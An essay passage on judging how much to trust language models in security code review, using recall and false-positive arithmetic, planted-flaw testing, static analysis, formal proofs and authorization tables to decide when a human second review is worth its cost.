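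More computation makes such lists longer. If a model notices a particular flaw in only 5% of its attempts, a benchmark that allows one attempt will usually record a miss, but 50 independent attempts have a 92% chance of finding it. If each attempt also produced two false alarms, there would be 100 in total, but a memory checker can discard those before anyone reads them, which makes so many attempts practical.

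For a missing authorization check, a person would have to go through the 100 false alarms, because there is no written access rule to test against. More computation therefore probably helps most with the classes that already have a good oracle, and it could widen the gap between classes even as models improve at all of them. The Firefox results are strong evidence that current agents can find memory-safety weaknesses in heavily tested code. They are much weaker evidence that agents can find flawed ownership checks in a web application, where Claude Opus 5 still missed about three out of five known flaws with Semgrep's standard prompt in August 2026.

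## Deciding how far to rely on a model in security review

When a model's review finds no flaws, the user must decide whether to release the code or pay for another check. The same decision arises when the review finds five injection flaws but no authorization flaws, because the result for authorization is still negative. The value of a negative result depends on the model's recall for that class of flaw, its false positive rate, and how likely the code was to contain such a flaw before the review.

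### The value of a clean report

Suppose a company has 1,000 components and expects from past experience that 200 of them contain an authorization flaw. Its model flags 5% of sound components, so 760 of the 800 sound ones get a clean report. If the model has 90% recall, it misses 20 of the 200 flawed components, and a component with a clean report has a 2.6% chance of being flawed (20 out of 780). With 20% recall, it misses 160, and the chance is 17.4% (160 out of 920), only slightly below the 20% the company expected before the review.

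For a prior chance p, recall r and false positive rate f, a component is flawed and gets a clean report with probability p(1 − r). It is sound and gets one with probability (1 − p)(1 − f). Dividing the first by the sum of the two gives

P(flaw | clean report) = p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

The same rule is simpler in odds:

odds after = odds before × (1 − r) / (1 − f)

A 20% chance of a flaw means odds of 1 to 4. If a model has a 5% false positive rate, a clean report multiplies those odds by 0.11 at 90% recall and by 0.84 at 20% recall. If recall and the false positive rate are equal, the multiplier is 1 and the report is useless. Rajan's system has 82.7% recall and an 85.0% false positive rate, which gives a multiplier of 1.15. Taken literally, a clean report from it would raise the chance of a flaw from 20% to 22%.

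| Recall | Prior chance 5% | Prior chance 20% | Prior chance 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.6% | 2.6% | 9.5% |
| 60% | 2.2% | 9.5% | 29.6% |
| 40% | 3.2% | 13.6% | 38.7% |
| 20% | 4.2% | 17.4% | 45.7% |

The table assumes a 5% false positive rate. At 90% recall and a 20% prior, raising that rate to 20% increases the result only from 2.6% to 3.0%, so recall matters far more here. The 40% row is close to what Claude Opus 5 achieved on missing ownership checks with Semgrep's standard prompt in August 2026.

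A clean report on a whole application can be stronger evidence than the table suggests if the model's misses are independent. If the application had ten missing checks and the model had a 20% chance of finding each, it would miss all ten only 11% of the time. But if the model overlooks them all for the same reason, such as not knowing the access policy, it is as likely to miss all ten as to miss any one of them.

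### When the average misleads

Overall recall is the average of the recall for each class, weighted by the share of flaws in that class. Take a model with 90% recall on injection and 20% on authorization. On a test with 80% injection flaws and 20% authorization flaws, it scores

0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 20% = 76%

In an application where 30% of the flaws are injection and 70% are authorization, the same model finds

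0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 20% = 41%

If the application has 100 flaws, the same model misses 3 injection flaws and 56 authorization flaws, so 95% of the remaining flaws are in the class it detects poorly. A second reviewer who divides their time evenly among all classes would spend much of it on classes with few flaws left.

Better detection of the strong class barely helps such an application. Raising injection recall from 90% to 98% would lift the test score to 82% but the application's recall only to 43%. A user therefore needs the model's score for each class and a rough estimate of the application's own mix of vulnerabilities. The obvious source is the application's bug tracker, but it records what earlier tools and reviewers found, so it probably understates the classes they were bad at finding.

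### SecLens and the worst class

Halder, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *SecLens*, include a score for a model's weakest class. They tested 12 models on 406 code samples from 93 open-source projects, half of them vulnerable and half repaired, in eight categories. The prompt included a hint about the category. Their "Worst Category Floor" is the lowest F1 that a model gets in any of the eight. These are results for five of the models when they saw only the function:

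| Model | Average F1 | Best category | Worst category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.628 | Data integrity, 0.680 | Authentication, 0.444 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.623 | Memory safety, 0.690 | Injection, 0.507 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.535 | Memory safety, 0.640 | Authentication, 0.191 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.361 | Server-side request forgery, 0.689 | Authentication, 0.000 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.293 | Server-side request forgery, 0.609 | Injection, 0.171 |

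Opus 4.6 found none of the authentication flaws, although it was the second-best model at detecting server-side request forgery. Halder and colleagues suggest that finding authentication flaws requires reading several files, which this set-up didn't allow. All these models are older than the strongest ones of December 2026.

Setting a minimum score is sound, but F1 is a poor choice for it because a model that flags every sample scores about 0.67 when half of them are vulnerable. Haiku 4.5 had 92.3% recall on authentication but an F1 of 0.545, which is consistent with flagging 12 of 13 vulnerable samples and 19 of 25 safe ones. A minimum F1 score would favor flagging too much, as Haiku 4.5 did, over flagging too little, as GPT-5.4 did with 9.7% recall on injection, though neither model is much use to a reviewer.

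When categories are small, chance also lowers the worst category's measured recall. If a model's true recall were 60% in each of eight categories with 13 flaws apiece, its lowest measured recall would average about 41%.

Halder and colleagues then weaken the floor by blending it into an overall grade for each kind of user. In the grade for a chief information security officer, the floor counts for 6 of 80 weight points. Opus 4.6 scored 51.0 out of 100 on that grade, and a floor of 0.444 instead of zero would have raised its score to about 55. A company that can't tolerate a blind spot would do better to set a separate minimum recall for each class it cares about, along with a limit on false alarms.

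### Testing on one's own code

No public benchmark has the same frameworks, access rules and mix of flaws as a given company's code. The company can measure the model's recall itself by testing it on code containing flaws that the company has already located.

Past flaws are one source of test cases. The testers restore the version of the code from just before each fix and run the model on it. These flaws are realistic, but the model's training data may describe the public ones, and the repository's history can reveal the fix. The test harness described in *The Augmented Auditor* (Tellier and Vincent, 2026) therefore withholds the CVE, the fix and the Git history from the agent. Past flaws also underrepresent the kinds of flaws that go undetected.

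Testers can plant flaws in code to see whether a model finds them. For missing authorization, a tester could choose 30 request handlers that check ownership, make 30 copies of the code, and remove the check from a different handler in each copy. The tester should also remove anything that gives the change away, such as a variable left unused. In some copies, the tester should remove the check from every similar handler, so that the model can't find the flaw just by noticing that one handler differs from the others.

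The model should also review the code without the planted flaws, because recall means little without the false positive rate. A detection should count only if the model's explanation identifies the planted flaw. The test has to use the same model, prompt and harness as the real reviews, because in Semgrep's comparison, changing only the harness changed one model's recall by a factor of 6.5.

Even a perfect result leaves room for misses. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of no misses in n independent flaws is (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest miss rate that the result doesn't rule out with 95% confidence:

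m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

| Planted flaws, none missed | Miss rate could still be |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

If the model misses one of 30 flaws, the upper limit on its miss rate rises to 15%. The tester needs 46 flaws to show at least 90% recall with one miss. Each class needs its own set of flaws, so a thorough test of five classes takes a few hundred.

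It takes far fewer planted flaws to show that a model is weak on a class than to show that it is strong. If the model finds 6 of 30 missing authorization checks, its recall is almost certainly below 40%, which is enough to show that a clean report on authorization means little. It makes sense to start with about ten planted flaws per class, then spend the remaining effort on the classes where the model does well.

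The 30 flaws must also differ from each other, because deleting the same line from 30 nearly identical handlers is closer to running one test than 30.

### Repeated runs and shared causes

If a single run finds too little, a natural response is to run the model again. How much that helps depends on why it missed the flaws. Each model below has 60% recall in one run:

| Flaws the model can find at all | Chance of finding each, per run | Recall in one run | Recall in five runs |
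|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60% | 60% | 99% |
| 75% | 80% | 60% | 75% |
| 60% | 100% | 60% | 60% |

In the top row, the misses are random, perhaps because the agent opens different files each time. In the bottom row, the misses all have the same cause, and running the model more times doesn't remove it. For example, the harness may never show the model a certain directory, or the access rule may be unwritten and known only to a product manager.

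A tester can tell the rows apart by running the model five times on the planted flaws and counting those it never finds. If it misses the same 12 of 30 every time, a sixth run would waste money. A different model may find some of the 12, but it will also miss any that the first model missed because of something outside the model, such as the missing rule.

The same caution applies to any pair of checks. Two reviewers who each miss 20% of flaws would together miss 4% if their misses were independent. But if the second misses 60% of the flaws the first missed, together they miss 12%. The best second check is therefore one that fails for different reasons than the first, and the right choice depends on the vulnerability class.

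### Static analysis for data-flow weaknesses

Static analyzers such as CodeQL follow data from source to sink across a whole program, the same way every time. But they produce many false alarms and miss any source or sink that nobody has specified. *On Improving the Adoption, Usability, and Retention of Static Application Security Testing*, a 2026 review of research on these tools, found that over two-thirds of the papers it covered cited false positives as a problem for developers.

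A language model can both add rules that CodeQL lacks and check the paths it reports. Tellier and Vincent, who test software for the French security company Synacktiv, built a pipeline in which an agent first looks for libraries that CodeQL's rules don't cover and adds the missing sources and sinks. CodeQL then lists every path from a source to a sink. A separate agent examines each path with about 25 lines of code on either side, and the pipeline tries to build a working exploit for the promising ones. The added rules go into a file that a person can review and reuse in later audits.

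A full run costs about $2 to $15 with a 27-billion-parameter model on the company's own machines. Tellier and Vincent report that it found a flaw in Argo CD, a deployment tool, that let an attacker run code without logging in. They give no recall figures.

The pipeline's main acknowledged limit is that it only considers flaws with a path from source to sink, so it can't catch a missing ownership check, however good the model is. The exploit step also needs a program that builds and runs, and some don't.

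### Fuzzing and proof for memory-safety weaknesses

A fuzzer can find an input that crashes a program, but it can't show that no such input exists, because it tries only a sample. A formal proof can show from the code that every input of a certain kind is safe. Such proofs used to take experts years.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude wrote proofs of this kind for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, so they already had fuzz tests. Claude turned those tests into formal specifications and then proved that the code meets them. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) puts the total length of the proofs at about 180 million lines. People don't have to read them, because a small program, the Rocq proof checker,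 verifies each step.

Trying to prove a program safe through formal verification also exposes its bugs. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, mentions hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in the XML library libexpat (CVE-2026-56132). category.xyz's *finding bugs that frontier models miss* reports that formal verification found bugs in the Monad blockchain that leading models had overlooked in the team's trials.

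A proof is much better than a clean report for the property it covers, since there is no recall to estimate. But the coverage is narrow. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the guarantees apply to 239 entry points, about two per library, and to inputs under 64 MB. They also assume a modeled version of a RISC-V processor and Linux. The proofs don't cover an application's calls to library functions that none of these entry points reaches.

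A program with a proof can still have security bugs. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes fuzzing a verified implementation of the compression format zlib. The proof was written in Lean and assumed that Lean's runtime was correct, but the fuzzing found a buffer overflow in that runtime. It also found a denial-of-service bug in behavior that nobody had specified, according to the account quoted on jmason.ie (2026). The same account calls the code otherwise remarkably robust.

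Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing what to prove. Their employer sells help with that choice, but the zlib case supports their argument. Memory safety suits proof well because its specification is the same for every program. For authorization, someone would first have to write down who may do what, and once they have, a test that takes much less effort than a proof can do most of the checking.

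### Written rules for authorization

The test that takes less work starts with a table that lists every request the application accepts, who may make it, and whose data it may act on. For the payment function in PublicCMS, the entry would be "the person who made the payment". A test script then logs in as a different user, tries to cancel the payment, and fails the build if the request succeeds. An application with 200 kinds of request and four roles needs at least 800 such checks, which a model can write and a computer can run in minutes.

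The table also gives the reviewing model the rule it would otherwise have to guess. In Anthropic's experiment with logic bugs, supplying the rule raised the number found from 11 to 20 out of 21, though those bugs did not involve user accounts.

Developers can make missing checks easier to find by having the framework refuse any request whose handler doesn't declare an access rule. A forgotten rule then causes an obvious failure instead of a security hole. This would not have prevented the Invenio vulnerability, because the `publish` method did declare a check, but that check ignored the draft.

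People still need to check the authorization table, because it may contain a wrong rule or omit a request, such as one that an old mobile app still uses. Human review of authorization is therefore more useful when someone who knows the product reads the table than when an engineer reads 200 handlers looking for a missing line.

### How people use a detector

In *Closing the Gap*, Steenhoek, Sivaraman and colleagues (2024) built a vulnerability detector that used CodeBERT to raise alerts and GPT-4 to filter and explain them. On a benchmark of Python functions, it had 80% precision and 32% recall. When 17 Microsoft developers tried it on their own projects, they commented on 51 alerts and found only 18% of them useful. About half of the alerts failed because the detector lacked context. In one case, it warned that an attacker could control a web address that came from an internal database.

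Only 53% of the participants trusted the alerts, and 30% said they lost trust because of frequent false positives. Participants couldn't report losing trust over missed flaws, because the tool doesn't display those. Yet by the formula above, a clean result from a detector with 32% recall lowers a 20% chance of a flaw only to about 15%.

The developers also misread the confidence score the tool showed for each alert, mostly using it to rank alerts by importance. A model will often give a higher score to a hard-coded password than to a missing ownership check, so ranking by confidence could put the more serious finding at the bottom of the list. Steenhoek and colleagues recommend a score that also reflects severity.

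False alarms were the biggest barrier to these developers' trust, although 59% of them would keep using the tool. In *False negative*, by contrast, Ami, Moran and colleagues (2023) interviewed 20 people who work with conventional static analyzers, and nearly all said they would accept more false alarms in exchange for fewer missed flaws. Some tolerated tools whose reports were 80% false. But an older survey of Microsoft developers, summarized in *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026), found that they would accept some missed flaws to get rid of false alarms.

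The two results are easier to reconcile if people tolerate false alarms only while the tool keeps finding real issues. One interviewee was willing to go through 100 false positives to find a few real issues, but had dropped analyzers that never found one. Interviews also record what people say they want. Only one of the 20 had chosen a tool by testing it thoroughly, while others went by price, reputation or a manager's decision.

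Ami and colleagues found that much of this confidence rests on circular reasoning. The practitioners used tools to catch what human reviewers overlook, but didn't worry about what the tools missed because they expected human reviewers to catch it. One of them, who worked with an internal analysis team, admitted that nobody ever reported a missed flaw or checked for one. If tools and reviewers are both poor at finding authorization flaws, those flaws can get past both checks.

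A clean report from a model could make a review worse if it leads people to look less carefully. Suppose a human reviewer working alone finds 60% of missing checks, and a model finds 20%. If a clean report lowers the reviewer's recall to 40%, the two together find 20% + 0.8 × 40% = 52%, which is less than the reviewer found alone. Using this model helps only if the reviewer still finds more than half of what it missed. If the model instead found 90%, the total would be 94% even with the reviewer's recall at 40%.

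Whether reviewers relax that much is uncertain. A trial could settle it by giving professionals the same flawed code and giving a randomly chosen half of them an AI report that lists no flaws. The 2026 evidence is mostly opinion. *Trust in Automated AI Vulnerability Scanning Collapses to 9%* (Muncaster, 2026) reports a survey by Cobalt, which sells penetration testing by human experts. The share of organizations that relied on AI automation alone for testing had fallen by 20 percentage points. *Less than one in ten of cybersecurity pros trust AI testing tools* (Fadilpašić, 2026) adds that over three-quarters of respondents said their AI scanners had missed critical flaws. This suggests distrust more than over-reliance, but Cobalt benefits from the result, and respondents can't report misses they never noticed.

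### Official guidance

Official guidance supports using several methods. NIST's *Guidelines on Minimum Standards for Developer Verification of Software* (2021) recommends eleven techniques, including threat modeling, static scanning, fuzzing and tests based on earlier bugs. It predates the common use of language models for code review, so it doesn't cover how much of this work a model can replace.

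Version 5.0 of the *Application Security Verification Standard* (2025), from the security non-profit OWASP, is more specific about authorization. It requires documented rules for who may use which functions and data. A separate requirement, explicitly aimed at IDOR, covers access to individual data items. A team that follows the standard would already have most of the table described above.

### Main reviewer or one check among several

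The best argument for making a model the main reviewer is that the alternative is often no review at all. One practitioner interviewed by Ami and colleagues asked whether a human could possibly go through every code change. Models can review every change, and they are improving quickly. The data-protection company Rubrik found so many potential flaws using Claude Mythos Preview that it rebuilt its review process around the model instead of adding human reviewers, according to SC Media's *Rubrik rebuilds code review pipeline after AI model finds numerous security flaws* (2026).

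Human reviewers miss flaws too, and few companies know how many. Requiring 90% recall from a model is unfair if the engineer it replaces doesn't have to meet any standard. Companies can fix this by testing both on the same planted flaws. If the model does better on a class of flaws, it should lead the review for that class.

Rubrik's experience shows that the model finds many flaws, but not how many it misses. SC Media adds that Rubrik published no figures. Rubrik also gave the model business and security context and chose not to automate every step of fixing the flaws. Without that context, the model would be a weaker reviewer, probably most of all for flaws that break a company's own rules.

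Using several checks has costs as well. Each adds false alarms and delay, and a check with the same blind spots adds little else. A second review is worth paying for when

chance of a remaining flaw × chance that the review finds it × cost of the flaw > cost of the review

Suppose a flaw would cost $500,000, a human review costs $20,000, and the reviewer would find 60% of what the model missed. After a clean report from a model with 90% recall, the chance of a flaw is 2.6%, and the review prevents about $8,000 in losses on average, less than it costs. With 20% recall, the chance is 17.4% and the review prevents about $52,000 in losses on average.

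The same company could therefore reasonably rely on a model alone for SQL injection and still pay a person to review authorization. It should repeat the calculation when it changes models, because a newer model may change which vulnerability classes justify a second review. For code that controls payments or medical devices, where a flaw could cost far more than $500,000, even a 2.6% chance would justify that review.
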